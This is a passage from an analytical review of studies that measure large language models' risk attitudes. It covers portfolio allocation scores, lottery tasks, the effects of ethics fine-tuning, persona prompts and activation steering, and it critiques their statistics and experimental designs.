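Gemma2-9b-it never bet any money but put about 70% of its money into the index fund. RakutenAI-7B-chat bet $1 every time and had the second-highest allocation score. Gemma-7b-it chose the gamble that only a risk lover has reason to prefer, but its allocation score was well below average. Sea-lion-7b-instruct comes closest to having a consistent persona across the tests, though its bet was only moderate.

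Flaws in the tests cause part of the disagreement. The Gneezy-Potters prompt is ambiguous, and if gemma2-9b-it took the winnings to include the stake, its bet of zero reflects correct arithmetic rather than extreme caution. That ambiguity and the errors in the recorded results could hide a real connection between betting and allocation. They explain less of the low correlation of 0.20 between the allocation score and the Eckel-Grossman choice, because the Eckel-Grossman prompt states every payoff plainly.

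The allocation task and the Eckel-Grossman menu disagree about how much risk the models take, as well as about how the models rank. Every average allocation score is 9 or lower, which implies a gamma above 1.5. An agent with such a gamma should choose A or B from the menu, for an average of at most 2. Only nine of the 50 models had an average that low. The other 41 took more risk on the menu than their allocation scores imply.

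### Self-descriptions and choices

Ouyang and colleagues offer a set of regressions as evidence for consistency across tasks. They asked each model 100 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, in random order, and counted the answers. They then tested whether these counts predicted the model's answers in each of the other four tasks, controlling for model size, temperature and model family.

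Each label's estimate, multiplied by 100, is the predicted difference, in the task's units, between a model that always chooses that label and one that always calls itself "risk-neutral".

| Task | Always "risk-loving" | Always "risk-averse" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | +3.6 | −1.2 (weak evidence) |
| Gneezy-Potters | +$82 | +$12 (could be chance) |
| Eckel-Grossman | −0.2 (could be chance) | −0.6 |
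| Allocation | +1.1 (could be chance) | −1.6 |

Every estimate that is hard to attribute to chance has the expected sign. The raw allocation scores also rise with self-described risk tolerance, averaging 5.3 for the eight models that always called themselves risk-averse, 6.8 for the three that always said risk-neutral, and 7.1 for the three that always said risk-loving. The labels therefore carry some information, but individual models can depart from the pattern considerably. Gemini 1.5 Pro always called itself risk-averse and scored 7.00, while chatglm3-6b always called itself risk-loving and scored 5.43.

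The $82 is only about a fifth of the average endowment. It combines bets from endowments of $10, $100 and $1,000, so the largest bets dominate it.

A more basic problem is that the regressions relate each task to the label but not to the other tasks. Suppose the label has a correlation of 0.4 with both the allocation score and the Gneezy-Potters bet. If nothing else connects the two tasks, their correlation with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The regression results are thus compatible with the low correlations between tasks. The regressions support the claim that self-descriptions carry some information about a model's choices, which is much weaker than the claim that each model has a stable risk persona.

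Many of the self-descriptions are also wrong if taken literally. For 18 of the 50 models, more than half of the self-descriptions were risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent should have an allocation score of 10, but none of the 18 averaged above 8. GPT-4 Turbo's self-descriptions were all risk-neutral, but it scored 6.34 and mostly chose cautious gambles from the Eckel-Grossman menu.

It is also unclear whether the labels are repeatable. In the main results, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 called itself risk-neutral in 54% of its answers and risk-loving in 4%. In a later table in the same paper, the unmodified model never called itself risk-neutral and called itself risk-loving in 61% of its answers. Its averages on the other tests are identical in the two tables. Either the model's self-description changed this much between two runs, or someone recorded it incorrectly.

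All of these comparisons are between models' answers to different questions. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behavior as agents.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

The best evidence for a risk attitude that carries over from task to task comes from Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks with little in common on the surface: steering a drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care as the vital signs change, and dividing a portfolio between assets of low, medium and high volatility.

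A model can choose aggressively because it has a high risk tolerance or because it underestimates the danger. To separate these two causes, Sun and colleagues had each player rate the danger from 0 to 100. They sorted the player's decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive, and related them to the ratings. A player's risk attitude is the average decision predicted across the whole range of danger ratings. Two models with the same attitude can therefore behave differently if one rates the danger higher.

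Each model completed 100 trials per task. The six models ranked in the same order from cautious to aggressive on the triage and investment tasks, which had a 1 in 720 probability of happening by chance. Five of them kept that order on the drone task, but Grok 4, the most cautious model on the other two tasks, was the most aggressive on this one.

The paper reports perfect agreement across the three tasks for the five models other than Grok 4, with a Kendall's W of 1.00. (W runs from 0 for no agreement among rankings to 1 for identical ones.) With all six models, W is about 0.62, and chance would produce agreement at least that strong about one time in ten. Removing a model because it breaks the pattern is a doubtful way to establish the pattern. The exclusion is partly justified because Grok 4 was also erratic within tasks. At similar danger ratings in triage, it made its most common decision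 only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for each of the others. But the paper kept Qwen3-Max, which rated the same drone conditions very differently from one trial to the next.

The method also depends on models using the danger scale in the same way. If one model writes 40 where another writes 60 for the same perceived danger, the first will look more cautious at every rating. This would happen in all three tasks, so a habit of giving low numbers could be mistaken for a consistent attitude to risk. The drone task measures caution by how often the player corrects for drift instead of moving forward, which may partly reflect steering skill.

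Even so, the perfect agreement between triage and investment is much stronger than any agreement found among the 50 models. The six models are newer, and the tasks give them more information than a one-line question that asks for a single number. Six models is also a small sample. The results make it plausible that some recent models have a relative risk attitude that extends beyond finance, but they don't show that the allocation score measures it.

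### One parameter for many portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested whether a single number, their risk-aversion parameter β, could account for a model's choices between many pairs of portfolios. This is a less ambitious test than agreement between subjects. After they removed the effect of option order, β and a measure of how strongly the model responds to the figures explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models' preference for one portfolio over the other. All twelve models were risk-averse, and the highest β was nearly four times the lowest.

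Another test checked whether each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. A model that prefers portfolio X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. The pass rate ranged from 86% of cases (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 100% (four models, including GPT-4o), so the models rarely contradicted themselves outright.

The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. Nobody should want this portfolio, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. Gemma 4 (31B) scored 0.12 out of 1 on the index that measures this, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 (8B) did best, with a score of 0.92, or a change of about 17%.

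However, the index makes indecisive models look steadier than they are. Llama's choices depend only weakly on the figures, so even a small change in its odds is equivalent to a large change in return. Dividing the change in odds by each model's sensitivity to return gives a shift equivalent to roughly 4 percentage points of return for Llama and 2 for Gemma, so Gemma is steadier by that measure. By either measure, an option that nobody should choose affects how strongly the models prefer one portfolio to another. This would matter little when one portfolio is clearly better, but it could reverse a close decision.

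Three of the twelve models also have allocation scores, so the two tests can be compared. The formula for V gives the share that a model with a given β should put in the index fund when dividing its money between the fund and the bond. The table shows the resulting score beside the actual one.

| Model | β | Allocation score implied by β | Actual allocation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 10 | 6.91 |
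| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 9.4 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 8.2 | 6.97 |

All three models were more cautious in the allocation task than in the choice between unnamed portfolios. Their order also changed. Gemma is the most risk-averse of the three by β but, by a very small margin, the least by allocation score. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two tests are similar in that both use returns and standard deviations and require an immediate answer. If results differ even between these two tests, an allocation score is unlikely to predict choices well in tasks that are less similar.

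Mikaelson and colleagues write that they did not fit a gamma or similar parameter to each model because existing research, including Buchanan and Foster, does not support a single stable utility function across models. That is a fair reading of the results across tasks, although it understates how well β worked within a single task.

### How well tests agree in people

It would be unfair to demand more agreement between tests from models than from people. In people, the correlation was 0.38 between the Eckel-Grossman and Holt-Laury tasks and about 0.25 between self-ratings and paid choices. Most of the correlations for the 50 models are only somewhat lower. Buchanan and Foster note that people's risk preferences are not consistent across all areas of life, and Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of someone who gambles with money but not with health. Sun and colleagues, by contrast,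 describe risk attitude in people as a stable disposition across such areas. Both can be partly right if people have a general tendency that explains only some of their behavior in each area.

Noise lowers the human correlations more than the models'. A person usually takes each test once, so her answer contains a good deal of noise, which pushes the correlation towards zero. If 60% of the variance in each of two tests reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.63 will appear as 0.38. Each model answered 100 times, which leaves noise of only about 1% in the average allocation scores. A correlation of 0.20 between model averages is therefore close to the true figure for those particular prompts.

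Tests can also rank subjects differently when the subjects have similar attitudes to risk. Even a crude test will roughly rank a group that ranges from daredevils to people who never gamble, but if everyone is moderately cautious, small quirks of each test decide the order. Sun and colleagues found that their six models occupied only a small part of the range covered by the 100 people. The 50 models may likewise differ too little in their real attitudes for four imperfect tests to rank them consistently. In that case, each model could have a genuine attitude to risk, but the allocation scores would do little to distinguish the models.

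Researchers can easily remove only one source of disagreement between the tests, the quirks of single prompts. Averaging over 20 wordings of each test would cancel most of the effect of any particular phrase. A rise in the correlations across the 50 models from about 0.2 to 0.6 would then mean that the four tests measure a common trait, which the original prompts had obscured. If the correlations stayed near 0.2, the tests would be measuring largely different things.

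## How fine-tuning, assigned roles and internal steering move the score

Training a model for one purpose can accidentally change its allocation score. Ouyang and colleagues argue that safety training regularly makes models more risk-averse, and their main evidence is an experiment with HHH fine-tuning. Other researchers have changed models' risk-taking deliberately, by assigning the model a role or altering its internal state while it runs. Their results help in judging what the fine-tuning changed.

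### Fine-tuning on 178 examples

Ouyang and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which they chose because it started with few ethical constraints. The training data came from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. It has 58 questions about harmlessness, 59 about helpfulness and 61 about honesty, each with a good answer and a bad one. The researchers trained one variant on each group of questions and a fourth on all 178, then gave each variant the risk tests 100 times.

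The researchers also tested whether the training had worked, using held-out questions. The original Mistral picked the good answer on 56% of the harmlessness questions, 50% for helpfulness and 47% for honesty. The variant trained on all three reached 100%, 95% and 100%. But each question offers only two answers, so the original did about as well as guessing. It may have had poor ethics or not understood the task, and the training would have raised its scores in either case.

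| Version of Mistral | Calls itself risk-averse | Self-rating | Eckel-Grossman (1 to 6) | Allocation score (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 6.28 | 4.50 | 5.84 (1.52) |
| Tuned to be harmless | 100% | 6.27 | 4.05 | 5.40 (0.49) |
| Tuned to be honest | 100% | 6.03 | 2.00 | 6.26 (0.79) |
| Tuned to be helpful | 100% | 7.02 | 2.00 | 6.92 (0.63) |
| Tuned to be all three | 100% | 4.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 (0.61) |

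The harmless and combined variants put less into the fund than the original model did. The honest and helpful variants put more into it, and these increases are too large to be sampling noise. Ouyang and colleagues write that the aligned models "exhibit significant reductions" in the allocation task, but this is true only of the harmless and combined variants. Under Merton's formula, gamma rises from 2.6 to 4.3 in the combined variant and falls to 2.2 in the helpful one.

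The helpful variant is neither clearly bolder nor clearly more cautious than the original model. It always describes itself as risk-averse and always picks the second-safest gamble on the Eckel-Grossman menu, but it invests more and rates its willingness to take risks higher than the original does.

The effects of the three kinds of example are also not additive. Separately, they changed the allocation score by −0.44, +0.42 and +1.08, which would sum to a score of 6.90 for the combined variant, but it scored 3.49, possibly because it was trained on three times as many examples as any of the others. To separate the effect of the amount of training from that of its content, Ouyang and colleagues would have needed a variant trained on 178 examples of a single kind. They would also have needed several training runs per variant, because runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

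All the fine-tuned variants give more uniform answers than the original model, whose answers had a spread of 1.52. A narrower spread can shift the mean by itself, as a lower temperature does. This alone could explain the changes of about 0.4 in the harmless and honest variants, but the combined variant's fall of 2.35 points is much harder to explain this way.

### What five models can show

In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues based their conclusion about alignment on Mistral alone. For the 2025 version of the paper, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) on all 178 examples. The table averages each model's scores on the three groups of ethics questions.

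| Model | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 90% | +11 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 65% | 85% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53% | 90% | +37 |
| Mistral (7B) | 51% | 98% | +47 |

They then tested whether the models that gained most on ethics also became most cautious. For each model, they took up to 500 answers from the fine-tuned version and subtracted the original version's average answer. They fitted a straight line to the results:

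change in allocation score = constant − 0.0255 × change in ethics marks

A gain of ten percentage points on ethics goes with a fall of about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-10 scale. The slopes for the other tests were steeper, at −0.045 for the self-rating, −0.051 for the Eckel-Grossman menu and −0.081 for the Gneezy-Potters bet. In that bet, models put 81 cents less of their $10 at risk for every ten-point gain on ethics. From these slopes, Ouyang and colleagues conclude that a 10% increase in ethics reduces risk appetite by 2% to 8%.

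The regression for the allocation task has an R-squared of 0.057, so the change in ethics accounts for about 6% of the variation in the answers. A low R-squared is less of a problem here because the change in ethics is the same for every answer from a given model, so it can't explain any of the variation among that model's answers.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. The regression uses 2,494 answers, but the change in ethics takes only five values, one per model, and more answers from the same models would not add to them. GPT-4o and Mistral, at the two ends of the range, account for nearly four fifths of the variation in that change, so the slope is close to a comparison of these two models. Ouyang and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the grouping of answers by model, but this adjustment is unreliable with only five groups. They round the slope's standard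 error to 0.01, so the slope could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.1 times its standard error. That range includes the usual significance threshold for a line through five points, which is about 3.

The regression also leaves out Mistral's honest and helpful variants. Both improved on ethics and invested more, the opposite of what the line predicts. Including them would probably have flattened the slope.

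Mistral is also awkward to rely on because its training gains were measured on a different number of test questions than those of the other four models, and because the fine-tuning seems to have damaged some of its abilities. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in five attempts fell from 70% to 17% for sentiment recognition, from 33% to 10% for riddles and from 30% to 0% for self-awareness. Ouyang and colleagues regard the fall in sentiment recognition as an exception that might have made the model more pessimistic. The other four models show no comparable loss. A model that has got worse at reading the tone of a text may answer an investment question differently for reasons unrelated to ethics or risk.

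### Telling the model what to prefer

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a contrary instruction would remove any strong aversion to risk that fine-tuning had given Mistral. They put a sentence such as "You are a risk-loving agent" in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The table gives the resulting allocation scores.

| Version of Mistral | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-neutral | Told to be risk-averse |
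|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.23 | 4.32 | 3.56 |
| Tuned to be harmless | 7.12 | 5.64 | 3.54 |
| Tuned to be honest | 7.30 | 6.56 | 4.27 |
| Tuned to be helpful | 8.70 | 7.19 | 4.53 |
| Tuned to be all three | 3.92 | 3.43 | 3.61 |

Risk-neutral and risk-loving investors should both answer 10, but no version does in either role. The models seem to treat the three labels as positions on a scale of boldness, with neutral somewhere in the middle. The original model's answers in the risk-neutral role had a spread of 3.11, almost as large as if it had picked whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random.

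Only the combined variant fits Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment creates a persistent bias towards caution that prompts cannot easily override. The other three variants' scores differ by 3.0 to 4.2 points between the boldest and most cautious roles, compared with 3.7 for the original. In the risk-loving role, the helpful variant invests more than the original.

The combined variant's behaviour looks more like rigidity than caution. It put slightly more into the fund when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-neutral. In all three roles it staked nothing in the Gneezy-Potters task and chose the second-safest gamble on the menu. The instruction still registered, because the model's self-rating fell from 6.22 in the risk-loving role to 4.08 in the risk-averse one. In the 2024 tests, a variant with the same training responded much more strongly to the recession figures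 than the original did, and responding to returns but not to labels is one feature of a real preference.

Developers' own training seems to have the opposite effect on how well models adopt an assigned role. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure clients' risk tolerance. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. A total score of 18 or less counts as low tolerance, and 33 or more counts as high. The models took the test without a role, as a bold investor such as a venture capitalist, and as a cautious one such as a retiree on a fixed income, with five wordings for each condition.

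| Model | No role | Bold role | Cautious role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), before training as an assistant | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), after | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), before | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), after | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

Without a role, both models were slightly more cautious after their developers trained them as assistants, by 2 and 4 points. Ouyang and colleagues found a change in the same direction. But the gap between the bold and cautious roles grew from 10 to 27 points for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen, so the trained models were easier to push towards risk, as one would expect after training to follow instructions. Perhaps training Mistral on 178 examples about ethics, most of which don't involve playing a role, weakened its ability to play one.

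### Personas

A prompt can also imply an attitude to risk without naming one. For *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, a large Qwen model wrote 400 short biographies, split equally between men and women and across four age groups. Two small models, Llama 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (7B), then took the role of each person and divided a one-month investment of $10 between an S&P 500 fund and a 10-year Treasury note. The table gives the average amount they put in the fund when the prompt used market figures for 2000 to 2023.

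| Persona | Llama 3 (8B) | OLMo 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $6.33 | $7.13 |
| Women | $5.11 | $6.50 |
| Aged 20 to 30 | $6.51 | $6.97 |
| Aged 50 to 60 | $4.31 | $6.40 |

These differences run in the same direction as those found in surveys and experiments on people. The $1.22 gap between men and women in Llama's answers is larger than the effect of harmlessness training on Mistral's score, although the two prompts differ. But Qwen wrote the biographies and may have given the men more daring jobs and hobbies. One of them, a software engineer in Dubai, is interested in day trading. To isolate the effect of gender, the researchers would have to change only the name and pronouns in each biography.

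The effect was far stronger when the models had to label the personas. Llama labeled 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse, and OLMo labeled 90% and 16%. These gaps look more like stereotypes than like the moderate differences in the amounts invested.

The effect disappeared in a third task, so a persona that changes an allocation by a dollar does not necessarily change choices between gambles. In this task, the models compared gambles with seven sure amounts, and the researchers fitted a curve to the switching points. For gains, Llama valued an amount x at x^1.218 when it played a man and x^1.219 when it played a woman. Both correspond to a gamma of about −0.22, which is slightly risk-loving. The researchers suspect that the models could not maintain a persona in such a complicated task. The prompt also stated each gamble's expected value, which may have led the models to use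 the same cut-off for every persona.

### Training a chosen risk attitude

Fine-tuning can set a model's risk attitude directly. Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries and used a formula, such as the one for u with a gamma of 1, to choose between them. Putting up to 40 worked examples in the prompt did not help models imitate these choices, but fine-tuning on such examples did, especially with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. After this training, Llama 3.1 (8B) matched the formula's choices on 92% of new lotteries when gamma was 1, and on 98% when gamma was −5, which is strongly risk-loving. Those choices were slightly random, so the formula itself would have matched them 94% of the time when gamma was 1 and almost 100% when it was −5.

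On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the trained models differed clearly in their readiness to take financial risks but much less in matters of health, recreation, ethics and social life. This is evidence against the idea that a model has one general level of caution that any training can change. If training on lotteries hardly changes answers about ethical risks, a large effect of ethics training on investments would be somewhat surprising. But the two experiments used different models and methods, and the effect need not be equally strong in both directions.

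### Changing one feature inside a model

Assigned roles and fine-tuning can change much more than a model's attitude to risk. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* compares role-like instructions with a narrower intervention in Gemma 2 (9B), which has an allocation score of 6.97.

As Gemma processes a text, each layer passes on a list of 3,584 numbers, its internal state. A single number contributes to many concepts, which makes the list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one, here with 131,072 entries called features. Only a few features are active for any given text, and researchers can often match a feature to a concept by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also add to a feature's activity while the model is running:

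new state = old state + α × d

where d is the feature's direction in the internal state and α is the strength of the change. The model's parameters and the prompt stay the same.

The researchers picked a feature labelled "avoidance and caution in various contexts". They asked Gemma to choose between an S&P 500 fund and Treasuries, and recorded the probability of each answer. As they strengthened the feature, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they told the model in the prompt to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, the probability moved in jumps, and it still did so with steps as small as 1%. GPT-5.5 also responded to such instructions in jumps, so the cause isn't simply Gemma's small size.

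Some of this contrast comes from the design. A small addition to the internal state can only change the probabilities slightly, and the researchers chose each α to produce even steps. Suppose the unsteered model picks Treasuries with a probability of 60%. A steering strength of 50% aims to close half the gap to 100%, which would raise the probability to 80%. The log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) must then rise from 0.41 to 1.39. If each unit of α raises the log-odds by 0.01, α must be about 98. Nobody tuned the prompts' wording this way, and even economists have no agreed definition of "20% more risk-averse".

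Telling Gemma to be 100% more risk-averse activated features for risk aversion, but it also changed features for other financial topics, in one case by about half as much. To test whether this mattered, the researchers offered Gemma a choice between two projects with exactly the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. No degree of risk aversion justifies choosing the less valuable project. Gemma switched to it when the instructions to be risk-averse became strong enough, but chose the better project at every strength of feature steering. An instruction about risk could also make Gemma answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise.

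Role instructions may change a model's score by worsening its financial reasoning, as well as by changing its risk preference. For example, worse reasoning may explain part of the original Mistral's drop from 5.84 to 3.56 in the risk-averse role. The combined variant's resistance to roles could therefore be an advantage.

It is less certain that the steered feature represents risk aversion as economists define it. The prompt contained no returns or standard deviations, only descriptions such as "higher risk" and "low risk", so a general tendency to avoid anything called risky would produce the same result. If the prompt included these figures, the researchers could check whether stronger steering lowers the share in the fund as a higher gamma would.

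### A direction found from the model's own choices

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) also altered the internal state of Gemma 2 (9B), but they derived the steering direction from the model's behaviour instead of a feature's label. They had Gemma choose 3,000 times between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the chosen gamble stayed and a new random one replaced the other. If Gemma's chance of picking a gamble is that gamble's share of the pair's combined appeal, then in the long run Gemma chooses each gamble in proportion to its appeal. The researchers then used the combination of internal numbers that best predicted this appeal as the steering direction.

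Adding this direction made Gemma choose the risky option more often in problems such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A direction based on Gemma's stated certainty equivalents also shifted its choices. A direction based on the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety" had little effect, which is some evidence that the other two directions capture more than a reaction to words about risk.

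The steering direction that changed Gemma's choices also changed how risky it rated 150 activities, from bungee jumping to forging a signature. Its bolder choices may therefore partly reflect lower estimates of danger, not just a stronger preference for risk. Steering worked best in late layers for choices and in earlier layers for ratings, so the two effects may be partly separable.

Steering also affected Gemma's moral language. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model towards risk, its completion of a sentence about stealing a cable television connection described this as "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. When they steered it towards caution, the completion described the theft as not ethical. More generally, steering towards caution produced more disapproving words. These are examples rather than measurements, but they make a link between ethics and caution more plausible,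 at least in this model.

### Does safety training make models cautious?

Comparisons between models give the claim only weak support. Ouyang and colleagues ranked models by allocation score and by position on a safety leaderboard run by the company Enkrypt AI. More cautious models tended to be safer, but the R-squared was only 0.084. The pattern is closer to the reverse among the four models in the fine-tuning experiment, out of five, that have an allocation score from before the training. Mistral had the lowest ethics marks and the lowest allocation score, 5.84. GPT-4o had by far the highest ethics marks and scored 6.71, while Qwen and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly above 7.

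Ouyang and colleagues say their fine-tuning changed GPT-4o only slightly because the model was already aligned, which left little room for change. They expect future models with stricter alignment to be more risk-averse, but newer evidence so far goes against this. Newer models have presumably had at least as much safety training as those of 2023 and 2024, yet Mikaelson and colleagues found them closer to risk-neutral in simple gambles.

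This doesn't rule out a causal effect, because newer models also calculate better, and a stronger tendency to maximise expected value could mask any increase in caution from safety training. Simple gambles also differ from investments. Some of the same models were strongly risk-averse when managing a fictional pension fund, where an effect of safety training on financial advice would be most likely to appear. But the results show that more safety training need not make models more cautious overall.

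Other side effects of training could raise the score. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* attributes a bias towards optimism about company news to the training that follows a model's initial training on text. An optimistic model would predict higher returns from the fund and invest more in it. The higher score of Mistral's helpful variant is consistent with this, although nobody measured its predictions.

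The HHH experiment lacks a control group. Ouyang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with its original, so they can't separate the effects of ethical content and fine-tuning in general. A better experiment would train separate copies of the same model on 178 good answers, the 178 bad answers to the same questions, and 178 answers about a neutral subject such as cooking, with several runs of each. If ethical content causes caution, the good answers should lower the allocation score relative to the cooking answers, and the bad ones should probably raise it. If all three lower the score by about the same amount, the cause is the fine-tuning itself.

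## What the score may represent and what it predicts

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an allocation score of 7 a hundred times in a row, and the average scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also round to 7. Merton's formula converts a score of 7 to a gamma of 2.1. The formula assumes that the investor weighed return against risk, but a model can arrive at a 7 in other ways.

### Five ways to arrive at a 7

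The answer may express the model's own preference, a lasting tendency, also seen in other tasks, to give up some return for safety. It may be conventional advice that the model recalls from text about investing. The model may be predicting what a typical investor would write. It may have calculated an optimum from the figures. Or it may tend to pick 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 10.

A researcher can try to separate these readings by changing one detail of the prompt at a time. The table shows what each reading predicts for a model that answers 7 to the original prompt. In the lower-return column, the fund's average return falls to 6.67%, which halves its advantage over the bond. On the reversed scale, 0 means investing everything in the fund and 10 means investing nothing in it.

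| Source of the 7 | Neutral asset names | Lower fund return | Reversed scale | Money belongs to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own preference | 7 | about 3.5 | 3 | may change |
| Recalled advice | hard to predict | 7 | 3 | about 7 |
| Typical investor | about 7 | somewhat below 7 | 3 | depends on the user |
| Calculated optimum | 7 | about 3.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Habit of picking 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| *Tests on the allocation task* | *untested* | *one small model* | *untested* | *untested* |

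Ouyang and colleagues varied only the endowment and the risk attitude they told the model to adopt. In their 2024 draft, they also varied the returns, but only for Mistral and its fine-tuned variants. The evidence for the other columns comes from related tasks.

A model would give nearly the same answers whether it had a risk preference or was calculating. Maximising expected return alone would give an answer of 10, so a model that calculated 7 must have used a value for gamma (risk aversion), perhaps one from a textbook. A gamma of 2 gives 7.5. The difference should appear in tasks with no figures to calculate with, such as steering a drone in the wind, where only a preference, not a portfolio formula, would affect the model's choices.

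### Changing the payoffs

Mistral responded only weakly to the recession figures, which fits recalled advice or a habit of giving certain numbers better than it fits a calculation. Newer models can respond very precisely to payoffs, but an experiment with a famous gamble suggests they do so only in some problems.

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value:

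½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected payoff is infinite, yet people offer only a small amount to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. They asked each model 30 times at a temperature of 0.7 and took its median answer. Twenty-six models named a finite amount, and the median across models was $10, which looks like human caution.

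The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value. But the limited game never pays more than the original and occasionally pays much less, so nobody who prefers more money to less should value it more highly. About half of the models had bid $10 or less for the original game, so at least eleven of them must have bid roughly twice as much for the worse game.

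No attitude to risk can explain this. More likely, the models arrived at the two answers in different ways. They could work out the expected value of the limited game, even though the researchers had switched off reasoning for nearly all of them. The original game has no usable expected value, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a low bid in it could come from a learned convention about reasonable numbers or from general caution.

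The allocation prompt resembles the original game, because a model can't calculate a best answer without first choosing a gamma. A model may therefore fall back on convention here even if it calculates well elsewhere. This also limits what an easier version of the prompt can show. If the fund returned less than the bond, a good model would probably answer 0, but it might still have recalled its answer of 7 to the original prompt.

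### Neutral names and irrelevant pictures

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) is the closest test of renaming. Zheng gave eight GPT models a repeated choice between a bond and a stock. The bond always pays $3, and the stock pays $10 or −$10. A good stock has a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad stock has a 25% chance. The model isn't told which kind of stock it has, but it sees the stock's payoff after each of six choices and then states the probability that the stock is good. Each model played 100 such rounds.

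If that probability is p, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. A risk-neutral investor should therefore buy it only when p is above 80%. One payoff of $10 raises p from 50% to 75%, which isn't enough. Two in a row raise it to 90%. If good and bad stocks are equally common, a risk-neutral investor who calculates correctly will buy the stock in about 21% of trials, and a risk-averse one will buy it no more often.

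The models bought the stock in 46% of trials. Their stated probabilities were accurate, averaging 49% when the correct average was 50%, so the models did not overrate the stock. Judged by their choices, the models as a group look risk-loving. The group includes GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose allocation scores imply a gamma of about 2.2.

Before each choice, the model also looked at a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. Although the prompt stated that the picture was unrelated to the investment, the models bought the stock less than 40% of the time after the most unpleasant pictures and about 52% after the most pleasant ones. Zheng reports an effect of 16.8 percentage points, or 1.68 points for each tenth of the pictures. There are only nine steps from the lowest tenth to the highest, however, which gives about 15 points. The probabilities the models stated hardly changed.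 The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models than in older ones.

Zheng then renamed the stock and the bond "Asset 1" and "Asset 2". The gap between the models' choices and their stated probabilities remained, so it does not depend on what the models learned about stocks and bonds in training. The gap also remained when Zheng instructed the models to use only their stated probability, and when the task had no pictures. These results count against the idea that the models calculate the optimal choice, at least in this game.

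Asset names may matter more in the allocation task, where three models were more cautious than when choosing between Buchanan and Foster's unnamed portfolios. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so testing this requires renaming the assets in the allocation prompt.

Researchers can also invent a convention. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) did this for a different question, describing two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and telling the model that people prefer one of them. In the allocation task, researchers could tell the model that most investors put 30% into Asset A. A model that relies on convention should then move its answer towards 3, while a model that calculates or has its own preference should not.

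Zheng also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on invented financial news. The version trained on good news bought the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on bad news. Training on invented restaurant reviews had a smaller effect in the same direction, with 51% after positive reviews and 42% after negative ones. The tone of training text can therefore change a model's risk-taking even when the text isn't about finance. This is another reason to want a control group in the HHH experiment, since its examples may differ from other text in tone as well as in ethics.

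### Reversing the scale

The models may have a habit of choosing certain numbers regardless of what the scale measures, since they gave similar numbers when they rated their willingness to take risks. Only reversing the scale would distinguish this habit from all four other explanations of the score, and no one has tried this yet.

A simple test could ask in half of the trials how much to put into the bond instead of the fund, with the same scale from 0 to 10 and a statement that the rest goes into the other asset. If the model responds only to the content of the questions, its average answers to the two should add up to 10. If it always picks 7, they will add up to 14. A total of 12 would suggest that both the content and a habit of picking certain numbers affect the answer.

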